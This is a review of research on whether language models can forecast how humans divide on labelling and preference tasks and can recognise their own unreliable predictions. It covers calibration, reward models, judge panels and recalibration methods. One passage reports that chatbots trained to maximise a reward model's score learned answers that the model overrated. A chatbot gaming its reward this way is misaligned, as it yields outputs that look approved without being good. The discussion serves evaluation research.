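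Asking an RLHF model to reason step by step reduced the gap in 72% of comparisons on random cases and 70% on divided ones. This suggests that the R1 models' weakness comes from their training rather than from reasoning itself. In a sample of 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart gave different forecasts, Ni and colleagues found that R1 usually reasoned as if all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while the RLHF model considered their different backgrounds.

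Even the better models were weak at spotting contested chatbot comparisons, the closest match to the support desk's drafts. The highest variance correlation was 0.23 on that dataset and 0.46 on hate speech. Five worked examples in the prompt improved forecasts on hate speech but worsened them on chatbot comparisons.

The results on divided cases should also be compared with a constant forecast of 50%, which would never be off by more than 17 points because the minority was always between a third and a half. The average gap for the language models was between 19 and 29 points, depending on the dataset and prompt. ModernBERT, a small text classifier that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels, had a gap of 9 points on the divided chatbot comparisons. But its variance correlation on the random comparisons was 0.003, so its forecasts were almost unrelated to how much people disagreed. Its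 gap on the divided comparisons may have been small because it put most of its forecasts near 50%.

### A flat guess can look like knowledge

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared the percentages that models wrote with answers from 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. Their alignment score is 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1's answers were surprisingly close to those of Mongolia, and the researchers suggested that the model might have picked up indirect signals about the country from regional media.

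A year later, the same researchers questioned that kind of result. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found that Mongolia ranked second of the 66 countries for another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which was trained on practically no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so any model that predicts fairly even percentages will fit them well. Guessing equal percentages for every option scores 0.863 for Mongolia, about the same as GPT-5's average over all countries.

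The table compares OLMo with the flat guess. The prompts did not name a country, so the scores show whose opinions the model's default percentages resemble. The last column shows how much of the flat guess's error the model removes.

| Country | Flat guess | OLMo's written percentages | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 18% |
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 46% |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 7% |

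OLMo's raw scores are almost equally good for Mongolia and the United States, but it does far better on the United States when its scores are compared with those of a guess that gives every answer equal probability.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) raised an earlier version of this objection, using questions from a US census survey and 43 models. On average, the models' adjusted token probabilities were no closer to the population's answers than to a flat distribution. How well the models seemed to match a subgroup depended on how evenly that subgroup's answers were spread, regardless of the models' training data.

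The simplest remedy is to build the flat guess into the score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, do this with

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ flat guess's distance)

A perfect forecast gets 100 and a flat guess gets 0. The score uses the flat guess's average distance over each dataset, because the formula would otherwise break down when people split evenly. The same formula gives about 38 for Claude Opus's written percentages in the earlier table and −52 for GPT-4's token probabilities.

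Across 20 datasets and 45 models, the best score was 40.8, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ten models scored below zero. The models did best on ordinary opinion surveys. They did worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas, and when predicting how people rate jokes, even the top models were often less accurate than a guess that split the answers evenly among the options. Forecasts were less accurate for specific groups than for the general population, and the gap was largest for groups defined by religious practice.

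More reasoning did not help much in these tests. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. Ni and colleagues did find gains for RLHF models, but on a different task. Annotators follow written guidelines that a model can reason about, while people answering a survey often go by instinct. The models in *SimBench* are all at least a year old, so current ones may well score higher.

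### Combining token probabilities with written percentages

*Speak vs. Know* mainly examines a conflict between the answer a model gives and the percentages it writes. Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each country. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest token probability differed from the one with the highest written percentage. For example, a model could write that most people in a country would choose A, but choose B when asked to answer as one of them.

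The written percentages and the token probabilities had top options about equally close to people's most popular answer. The written percentages fitted people better mainly because of their spread, which Liu and colleagues measured by normalised entropy, where 0 means everything is on one option and 1 means a flat distribution. People's answers averaged 0.77. The written percentages were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

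They propose a weighted average of the two:

mixture = *w* × token probabilities + (1 − *w*) × written percentages

The weight *w* is fitted to keep the mixture close to the written percentages, with a penalty whenever the mixture's top option differs from the top token. Suppose the token probabilities for options A to D are 21%, 65%, 10% and 4%, and the written percentages are 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. At *w* = 0.2, the mixture is about 36%, 41%, 14% and 9%. B leads, as it does in the token probabilities, but the spread is still close to the written percentages.

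Across six models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, the mixture's top option matched the model's own answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages. The mixture's entropy was 0.73, close to the human average of 0.75. But its distance from the real shares was 0.338, larger than the 0.288 for the written percentages.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. Liu and colleagues' score is the rate of agreement with the model's own answers minus the distance, with both weighted equally, and the mixture scores higher on average for all six models. That score suits someone who will run the model as a simulated respondent and wants to measure what it will do. Someone who only wants to forecast people should keep the written percentages, because the mixture makes the forecast worse. This holds even when the average entropy is correct,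 since a forecast can have the right spread and still favour the wrong option.

With the mixture, Mongolia falls from second to tenth place for OLMo. Any sharper distribution would tend to fit a flat population less well, so the fall alone doesn't show that the new ranking is right. Liu and colleagues provide some independent evidence by testing the models on everyday knowledge about 11 of the countries, such as food and festivals, and correlating the results with the alignment scores. The mixture gave a higher correlation than the written percentages in 10 of 12 comparisons. But 11 countries is a small sample, and comparing each score with a flat guess addresses the Mongolia problem more directly.

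### Average fit and knowledge of error

With a suitable baseline, these surveys can show how well a model's forecasts fit a group on average, but not whether the model can identify which of its forecasts are wrong. An average distance of 0.22 could come from a model that misses every question by 0.22, or from one that is exactly right on half the questions and misses the rest by 0.44. A researcher could rely on the second model's accurate forecasts only with some way to identify them.

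A forecast can have a low average error without containing any information about which promotions work. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compares models with simple baselines on a consumer survey that tested 12 kinds of promotion. One baseline always forecasts the overall share of people who bought the product, whatever the promotion. Its average error was only 0.013.

A written percentage doesn't include a measure of the model's confidence in it, so a written 60% can still reflect either known disagreement among people or the model's own uncertainty. Variance correlation doesn't show which, because it measures how well a model identifies the cases on which people disagree, and a model that correctly predicts a 6-to-4 split can still get a unanimous verdict wrong.

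To test whether a model can recognise its bad forecasts, a researcher would need a second number for each question, such as the model's estimate of its own error, to compare with the actual error. This matters most for populations that nobody has surveyed, where, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, the accuracy of the written percentages cannot be checked in advance.

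## Tests of whether models recognise their unreliable predictions

A model's confidence is useful for deciding which predictions to trust only if it is lower when the prediction is wrong. Researchers have tested this on predictions of one person's preference, on reward models, on predictions of how annotators divide, and on panels of judge models. In some tests confidence clearly helped identify wrong predictions, and in others it was no better than guessing.

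### Predicting one person's preference from a profile

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) provides the best evidence that a model can distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones. The researchers gave four models a real person's profile, a question and two possible answers. Each model predicted which answer that person had preferred and rated its certainty from 1 to 100. The datasets included PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on conversations with chatbots, and OpinionQA, which contains people's answers to American opinion surveys.

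Dong and colleagues split the forecasts into high and low certainty at a threshold of 80. The table gives the number of forecasts in each group and the share that were right.

| Model | PRISM, high certainty | PRISM, low certainty | OpinionQA, high certainty | OpinionQA, low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.0% of 120 | 70.3% of 871 | 80.2% of 480 | 60.2% of 2,535 |
| Command R+ | 89.3% of 149 | 68.9% of 852 | 2 out of 2 | 61.6% of 3,013 |
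| Llama 3 70B | 75.2% of 758 | 62.5% of 240 | 70.6% of 1,366 | 56.6% of 1,640 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% of 773 | 59.5% of 227 | 56.8% of 2,890 | 56.9% of 102 |

(These percentages come from the published counts. Dong and colleagues print 90.8% and 80.4% for GPT-4's high-certainty forecasts, which doesn't quite match their own totals.)

With 120 forecasts, the 90% figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a 20-point gap. The bigger practical limitation is that GPT-4 stated high certainty on only 12% of the PRISM cases and 16% of the OpinionQA cases. A support desk with similar results would still have to send about seven in eight drafts to its reviewer.

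Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are much worse than GPT-4 at estimating their own certainty. GPT-3.5 had no gap on OpinionQA. But Llama 3 had gaps of 13 and 14 points, and its high-certainty groups were several times larger than GPT-4's. It stated high certainty on three quarters of the PRISM cases, so its group must include many harder cases that GPT-4 would have left out. If each forecast is labelled only "high" or "low", GPT-4's AUROC works out at 0.55 on PRISM and 0.56 on OpinionQA, and Llama 3's at 0.56 and 0.57. The exact certainty scores would probably give higher values, especially for GPT-4, whose scores were more spread out.

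Jung and colleagues also found a low AUROC, about 0.55, for GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence, so the two results conflict much less than they first appear to. A model can identify a small group of easy cases very well and still rank the rest almost at random.

Dong and colleagues then removed facts from the profiles to see whether certainty would fall. When they gave GPT-4 only a person's religion, the number of high-certainty forecasts it made on OpinionQA fell from 480 to 10, and its overall accuracy fell from 63% to 59%.

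On PRISM the number fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right on 88% of them. Its overall accuracy was 72.7% with either the full profile or religion alone. Since the full profile added almost nothing, GPT-4 must have been predicting which answer people in general would prefer. Dong and colleagues suggest that one answer in these pairs was often plainly better. High certainty on PRISM was therefore more a sign that the pair was easy than that GPT-4 had an accurate picture of the person.

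When Command R+ was given religion alone, the number of its high-certainty forecasts on PRISM rose from 149 to 214, even though their accuracy fell from 89% to 78%.

Groups of three people made the same kind of forecast on 300 OpinionQA cases. Their majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. On high-certainty cases, GPT-4 was right on 38 of 48 and the people on 30 of 42. Dong and colleagues say that GPT-4 surpassed people on these cases, but the difference is small enough to be chance. People found the task hard too, which suggests that the profiles often lacked the information needed.

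All four models date from 2023 and 2024. Stated confidence varies a lot between newer models on factual questions, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

### Reward models and divided annotators

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers implies a probability that a person will prefer the higher-scored one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 implies a probability of 88%. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked these probabilities for Anthropic's reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They grouped pairs of answers by score gap and counted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored answer. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

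This is average calibration on pairs similar to the training data, which a model can achieve even if it cannot tell contested pairs from clear ones.

Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in other reward models when they sorted pairs by how much the annotators agreed. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. About 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The table shows the average probability that Bradley-Terry reward models gave to the answer they favoured.

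| Human verdicts on the pair | MultiPref, trained on majority labels | MultiPref, trained on all labels | HelpSteer2, trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2, trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

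The reward models' probabilities are almost as high on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, and on MultiPref they are highest where people disagreed most strongly. The probabilities do fall on ties, so the models can apparently detect that two answers are about equally good, but not that two answers differ in a way that splits opinion. The most common cause of disagreement was length, and a long answer is easy to tell from a short one.

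Training a Bradley-Terry model on all the labels rewards nearly equal scores for a pair that people disagree on, so the formula doesn't make this result inevitable. The models hadn't learned which pairs people disagree on.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose two pairs of answers both have a gap of 1 between their means, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for each answer in the first pair and 2 for each answer in the second. If the rewards are treated as independent, the predicted chance that a random person prefers the higher-scored answer is 92% for the first pair and 64% for the second. An ordinary reward model with a gap of 1 would give 73% for both pairs.

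Each model was tested on separating divided pairs from agreed ones, scored by AUROC. This is the chance that the model scores a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so it measures how well the model detects human disagreement, not wrong forecasts. Ordinary reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. The version with means and standard deviations scored 0.615 and 0.582. Another version, which predicts how annotators will spread their ratings from 1 to 5, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The best model on each dataset gained about 0.16 over the ordinary reward model and identified the preferred answer about as often.

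An AUROC of 0.65 is still weak, but the gain shows that training on a single score had discarded some of the information available from the answers.

Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a chat model acting as a judge. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, so it was somewhat less decisive when people disagreed. However, the researchers asked the model which answer was better, not how people would divide.

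Bai and colleagues also found that good average calibration breaks down when training pushes answers towards very high scores. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained chatbots to maximise the first model's score. Early in training, both models gave similar scores to a chatbot's answers. Later, the first model's scores rose above the second's because the chatbot had learned to give answers that the first model overrated. A support desk could run into a milder form of this problem if it generated ten drafts and sent the one with the highest predicted approval, because that draft is more likely than the others to be one the model overrates.

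Whether a reward model's prediction counts as wrong depends on whose verdict it is meant to predict. In another test, the reward model was confidently wrong on three comparisons in which the better answer was an admission of ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. In one, somebody asks how American presidential elections work, and the worse answer is fluent but contains subtle mistakes. Researchers had decided which answer was better, whereas the reward model had learned to predict crowdworkers' preferences. Crowdworkers may well have preferred the fluent answer too, in which case the model predicted their verdict correctly despite misjudging the answer's quality.

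### Confidence in a forecast of shares

Lail tested a model's stated confidence on a task where the correct forecast is known exactly. He made up 500 three-sided dice with different biases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, forecast how 100 rolls would divide among the three sides, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The descriptions had four levels of detail, with 125 dice at each level. Lail measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and true shares, which is twice the total variation distance.

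| Information in the description | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak: the die is weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 (Lail gives both) | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

Confidence was highest when the model had no information and low when the forecast was almost exact. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with larger errors (rank correlation 0.22). Rewording the prompt didn't reveal the lack of information either. Forecasts from Lail's three versions of the prompt agreed most closely on the dice for which the model had no information, because it predicted equal shares every time.

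The ratings may measure something other than what Lail had in mind, so they don't establish that the model has no access to its own uncertainty. Most dice are fair, so the rating of 90.9 could reflect confidence that an undescribed die is fair, which would be reasonable in ordinary life but wrong about these dice. Once the description mentions that the die is weighted, predicting equal shares is a pure guess, and a rating of 0.4 is understandable.

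The confidence rating of 14.8 for nearly perfect forecasts is harder to explain. The model may have rated its chance of predicting the 100 rolls exactly, which is small even for someone who knows the true bias. Or it may produce poor confidence numbers. Lail's paper doesn't give the wording of the question, so readers can't tell from the paper alone which explanation is right. He describes the confidence as calibrated when information is nearly complete, which doesn't fit the 14.8 rating. A question such as "How many percentage points is your forecast likely to be off by?" would have been a fairer test.

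Lail ran a second test on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. GPT-5.6 Terra forecast how the annotators would divide, with an average error of 0.458. Two random halves of the annotators differed by only 0.158, so the model's error was about three times the noise in the labels. Its stated confidence averaged 90.3. The rank correlation between confidence and error was −0.13, so higher confidence was only very weakly associated with lower error. People had actually disagreed about these sentences, so the explanation about fair dice doesn't apply.

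Even so, it isn't obvious what a stated confidence of 90% should mean here. A forecast that a reviewer will approve either comes true or doesn't, but a forecast of shares is always off by some amount. Without a stated tolerance for error, there is no event whose frequency could be compared with the 90%. Lail's results show that the stated confidence is nearly useless for ranking forecasts, but they can't establish overconfidence in the usual sense.

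### Separating ignorance from disagreement

Because the model's stated confidence failed, Lail estimates how reliable each forecast is from other evidence. His method treats the forecast as a number of human votes. If the model predicts 60% approval and its forecast is worth five votes, it counts as three votes to approve and two to reject. The method then adds any real votes on the case. A small regression learns how many votes a forecast is worth, using clues such as how closely the case resembles labelled cases.

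The method then splits the uncertainty about the next vote into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement + ignorance

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the combined forecast, −Σ *m* ln *m*, where *m* is the predicted share for each option. Expected disagreement is the average entropy of the true splits that are still plausible given the votes. The remainder is ignorance, and it equals the amount that one more vote would reveal, on average, about the true split. Applied to three of the support desk's drafts, the formula gives these values:

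| Draft | Predicted split | Evidence, in votes | Total uncertainty | Expected disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 to 40 | 50 | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.010 |
| Second | 60 to 40 | 5 | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.090 |
| Third | 80 to 20 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.084 |

Ranking by total uncertainty puts the first draft ahead of the third, although another vote on the first would reveal almost nothing.

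On the dice, the two estimates measured different things. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true spread of the die's outcomes. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the true spread and −0.12 with the error. But Lail gave the regression each description's level of detail, which is a very good clue to what information the model lacked and is seldom labelled in real cases.

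On ChaosNLI, Lail revealed between zero and ten votes per item and used different rules to choose the 10% of items that would get more votes. He then added up how much the extra votes reduced error across the 311 chosen items.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest votes so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the model's forecast | 8.2 |
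| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. The 95% interval for the advantage runs from 1.7 to 11.9. However, Lail's planned main comparison used a slightly different measure of ignorance, and its result was inconclusive (an advantage of 4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4).

Asking about the items with the fewest votes worked practically as well as Lail's method. In the regression, nearly every forecast was worth about five votes, so the estimated ignorance depended mostly on how many real votes an item had. The experiment on real data therefore supports counting votes, but it doesn't show that the method can find cases the model understands poorly. Lail acknowledges this and says that no public dataset has both many labels per item and items that differ clearly in how familiar they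 are to the model.

### Judges that agree and are wrong together

Another way to look for doubtful forecasts is to check whether several models agree. This works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined 17 judge models on 17,325 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. The majority of the judges disagreed with the human voter in 34.3% of the test comparisons. If each judge agreed with the voter 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would agree with the voter about 90% of the time.

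Ba and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to shared biases, since judge models have overlapping training data and similar preference fine-tuning. Shared biases probably explain some of the errors, but all 17 judges are also scored against the same human vote. If eight people in ten would choose answer A and the voter is one of the other two, every judge that predicts A is wrong at the same time, even if none of them is biased.

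The split in the judges' votes had an AUROC of 0.625 for finding the majority's errors. The entropy of the judges' average token probabilities, which reflect how strongly each judge preferred an answer, reached 0.674. Ba and colleagues' score, SCUR, reached 0.696 and requires no human labels. It starts from a statistical model with three main components: how strongly the panel prefers one answer, how closely each judge follows that preference, and how much the verdicts shift when the answers swap places.

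From this model they calculate three warning signs. One rises when the shared preference is weak. Another rises when a judge's probability is uncertain or clashes with what the other judges imply, and the last when swapping the answers changes the probabilities. They convert every warning sign to a percentile *z*, from 0 to 1, by comparing it with other unlabelled cases, and combine the percentiles:

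SCUR = 1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3)

A single extreme warning sign can produce a high SCUR score. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges chose answer A and the human voter chose B. Two of the warning signs were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the effect of swapping the answers was among the largest in the dataset. The SCUR score was 0.967, although the case would have looked perfectly safe from a count of the judges' votes. A bias shared by the judges explains the disagreement better than an unusual voter does, because the quality of an answer doesn't depend on its position.

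The majority was wrong 19.5% of the time in the half of the test comparisons with the lowest SCUR, compared with 25.2% in the half with the most agreement. SCUR was also useful when the panel looked confident, meaning that it gave one answer an average probability of at least 80%. In those cases, SCUR had an AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.596 for the best of four simpler measures. On LLMBar, a much smaller set of comparisons with expert labels, SCUR's AUROC in confident cases was close to chance, at 0.539.

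Across all the Chatbot Arena comparisons, the improvement over averaged token probabilities is modest (an AUROC of 0.696 against 0.674). It is unclear how much more improvement is possible, because each comparison is scored against a single vote and human disagreement limits the AUROC that can be reached. Ba and colleagues would need several votes per comparison to estimate that limit, and to distinguish cases where the panel was biased from cases where the voter was in the minority.

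### Why the results differ

GPT-4's certainty was useful in 2024 and GPT-5.6 Terra's was almost worthless in 2026, so the age of the models doesn't explain the pattern. The tasks differed too much to compare the two models fairly, and one difference that probably matters is what the confidence referred to. Dong and colleagues asked how certain the model was that a particular person had chosen a particular answer, which is either true or false, while Lail asked about confidence in a set of percentages. Reasoning models did well on the life-expectancy test described earlier, which asked for the probability that a guess was within a given number of years. A forecast of shares could use the same kind of question, asking for the probability that the forecast is within a given number of percentage points.

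Whether high entropy signals an unreliable prediction depends on what the model is predicting. When a model correctly forecasts a 6-to-4 split, its high entropy is a good reason to doubt its prediction of one reviewer's verdict, but not its forecast of the split. This would explain why entropy was a fairly good indicator of error on Chatbot Arena, where the target was one person's vote, but had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with error on ChaosNLI, where the target was the split.

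Zhang and colleagues' reward models miss human disagreement, so their confidence mainly misleads someone who needs to predict an individual's verdict. Zhang and colleagues achieved a better AUROC by predicting a distribution of rewards, which would help with that problem, but this result doesn't show whether the predicted distribution is itself reliable. GPT-4 became much less certain on OpinionQA when it had less information about a person, which is better evidence that a model can recognise when it lacks information.

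A support desk could run the same kind of check without collecting many votes per draft. It could hide the customer's message, give the model only the drafted reply, and see whether the model's confidence in its prediction of the reviewer's verdict falls. If accuracy drops but confidence doesn't, the confidence doesn't reflect how much information the model has been given about the case.

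## Methods for correcting confidence and deciding when to ask a person

A support desk can often get usable confidence from an unreliable model without retraining it. It can correct the model's confidence numbers, extract a better signal from the model, or choose a threshold that is safe even if the numbers are wrong. All of these methods need human verdicts, and some also need access to the model's internals or many extra runs. Spectrum Tuning and the reward models that predict a spread of ratings, described earlier, do require training a model. The table shows what researchers used in the tests below.

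| Method | Human-labelled cases | Access needed | Runs per case | Can improve the order of cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 16 or more | Any confidence number | 1 | No |
| Linear probe | Thousands | Internal activations | 1 | Yes |
| Learned confidence ranking | About 3,000 | Token probabilities | 155 | Yes |
| Threshold with a guarantee | 500 | Any confidence number | 1 or more | No |
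| Intervals for ratings | 100 to 800 | Token probabilities | 1 | Barely |

(The 16 cases for temperature scaling had known right answers, not human verdicts.)

### Recalibration on labelled cases

Recalibration compares a model's confidence with known outcomes and learns a rule for adjusting it. Temperature scaling, introduced earlier, always leaves 50% at 50%. Platt scaling can also shift the numbers:

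corrected log-odds = *a* × log-odds + *b*

If a model predicts approval too often, a negative *b* lowers every probability of approval. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, for example, 50% becomes 38%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher confidence should never mean a lower chance of being right. Suppose a model made ten predictions each at 80%, 85% and 90%, and got 6, 8 and 7 of them right. The 90% group did worse than the 85% group, so the method merges them and gives both their combined accuracy, 15 out of 20. The corrected confidences are 60%, 75% and 75%. Because the method assumes so little, it is useful with plenty of labels but fits noise when there are few.

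Rescaling doesn't change AUROC, and Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the same holds for any strictly increasing correction. Isotonic regression can lose information because it can assign the same corrected confidence to cases that started at 85% and 90%.

### Whether a correction transfers to another task

Staff at a desk that has labels for complaints might hope to reuse the same correction for refund requests. Afrin and Shihab tested this kind of transfer 1,176 times, with 13 judge models and eight tasks that included maths, programming and summarising. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. The study determined correctness by fixed rules, such as running the code or comparing the text with a reference answer, rather than by human verdicts, so its results apply to the desk only indirectly.

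In each transfer, they fitted a correction on 24 cases from one task and tested it on 24 cases from another. For comparison, they fitted corrections on 16 separate cases from the new task. The table covers the 448 main transfers. The Brier scores combine the reported average for uncorrected confidence with the reported changes.

| Correction | Cases used to fit it | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
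|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | Another task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | Another task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | Another task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% and 9%, but the first figure is for Platt scaling with labels from the old task and the second is for temperature scaling with labels from the new task. Using labels from the new task reduced the share of harmful transfers from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling, which could easily be chance. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its second constant reflects how often the judge was right on the old task. In a fifth of the fits,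 *a* was also close to zero, so the correction gave nearly every case the same confidence.

The best average score, 0.243, was barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 50%. The average AUROC was only 0.611, so the judges' confidence contained little information about which answers were right. Recalibration mostly removed the penalty for overconfidence.

Platt scaling fitted on another task did more harm to better judges. Four newer models started with an average Brier score of 0.299, and this method made their scores worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the same method worsened its score by 0.052. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved its score by 0.052 and never made it worse. This result comes from one model and small samples, but it makes sense because a wrong correction can do more damage to probabilities that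 are already fairly good.

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task. Suppose a model gives every refund request a 50% chance of approval. Reviewers might approve 25% of the requests or 75%, and the unlabelled requests would look the same in both cases. Any single probability will be at least 25 points off in one of these cases. This argument applies to human verdicts as much as to right answers.

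Recalibration can also make an existing threshold unsuitable. When Afrin and Shihab kept accepting anything with at least 50% confidence, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the accepted share from 74% to 37%. The average penalty per decision, counting an abstention as half an error, rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A team that changes its confidence numbers therefore has to choose its threshold again.

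### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates confidence from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) took the activations at the last token of a judge's output and trained a weighted sum of them to predict whether the verdict was right. They fitted the weights by minimising the Brier score and chose which layer to use with validation data. The probe doesn't change how the judge reasons or answers, and it adds almost no computation. But the user needs access to the activations, which rules out most models offered through a company's interface.

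The probes were trained on PPE, a dataset that includes 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers and 12,700 comparisons where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on the human preferences.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten runs | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
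| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.171 |

The probe had the lowest ECE for three of these four judges and came close to the ten-run vote for Qwen, with about a tenth of the compute. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labels for the same kind of case, while the other two methods were not recalibrated on those labels. Applying temperature scaling to them might have closed much of the gap.

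On RewardBench, an easier set of comparisons, the probe did worse than stated confidence for all six dense judges tested (those that use the whole network for every token). For Llama 8B, the probe's ECE was 0.145, compared with 0.038 for stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probes give cautious estimates, which score poorly when the judge is nearly always right, and they argue that caution is desirable in medicine or law. The result is also a transfer failure like those in the recalibration audit, because the probe learned how often judges fail on PPE and underestimated their accuracy on easier cases. For a support desk, this caution means sending the reviewer many drafts that didn't need checking.

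Verdicts with the highest probe confidence were right more often than those with the highest stated confidence, although there were fewer of them. This suggests that the probe improves the ranking of cases as well as the confidence values, but the main results don't include AUROC, which would measure the ranking directly.

### Learned confidence ranking

If a judge's confidence values rank the cases poorly, one can train for the ranking directly. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) start from Simulated Annotators, which shows a judge several annotators' past verdicts and averages its forecasts. With five annotators and five examples each, they run the judge on every non-empty selection of one annotator's examples, which gives 31 selections per annotator and 155 forecasts per case. A small neural network turns the 155 probabilities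 into one confidence value.

The network learns from pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with the human verdict and one where it disagreed. Training penalises the network unless it gives the first case a higher confidence by at least some margin. A larger margin separates the cases more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the method adjusts the margin during training. The researchers used about 3,000 extra labelled cases for each dataset.

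The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. HH-RLHF contains human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Token probability | Simulated Annotators | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.554 | 0.647 | 0.713 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.754 | 0.751 | 0.784 |
| TL;DR | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.702 |

These are real gains on human preferences, and the smaller Mistral-7B improved by similar amounts on most datasets, for example from 0.582 to 0.667 on AlpacaEval. Part of the gain comes from training on labels, since the same network with an ordinary ranking loss reached 0.659 for Qwen on AlpacaEval, about halfway between Simulated Annotators and the full method. Whether the improvement is worth 155 runs per case depends on how much a reviewer's time costs.

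### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A team can skip recalibration if it only needs a confidence threshold for sending drafts without review. It can look for the lowest threshold at which the disagreement rate on labelled cases is acceptable. Because that observed rate may be low by chance, Jung and colleagues use an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.

Suppose the desk tolerates 10% disagreement and has 500 drafts with known verdicts. At a threshold of 95%, the model's confidence is high enough on 200 of them, and the reviewer disagreed with 12 of its predictions. The observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could be higher. The upper bound is the largest rate *R* for which

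P(12 or fewer disagreements in 200 cases, if the true rate is *R*) ≥ 10%

This gives about 8.8%. If the true disagreement rate were any higher, a sample with 12 or fewer disagreements would occur less than one time in ten. Since 8.8% is below the tolerated 10%, the threshold passes. The desk then tries lower thresholds, in an order fixed in advance, until one fails.

| Threshold | Accepted drafts | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
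|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | Pass |
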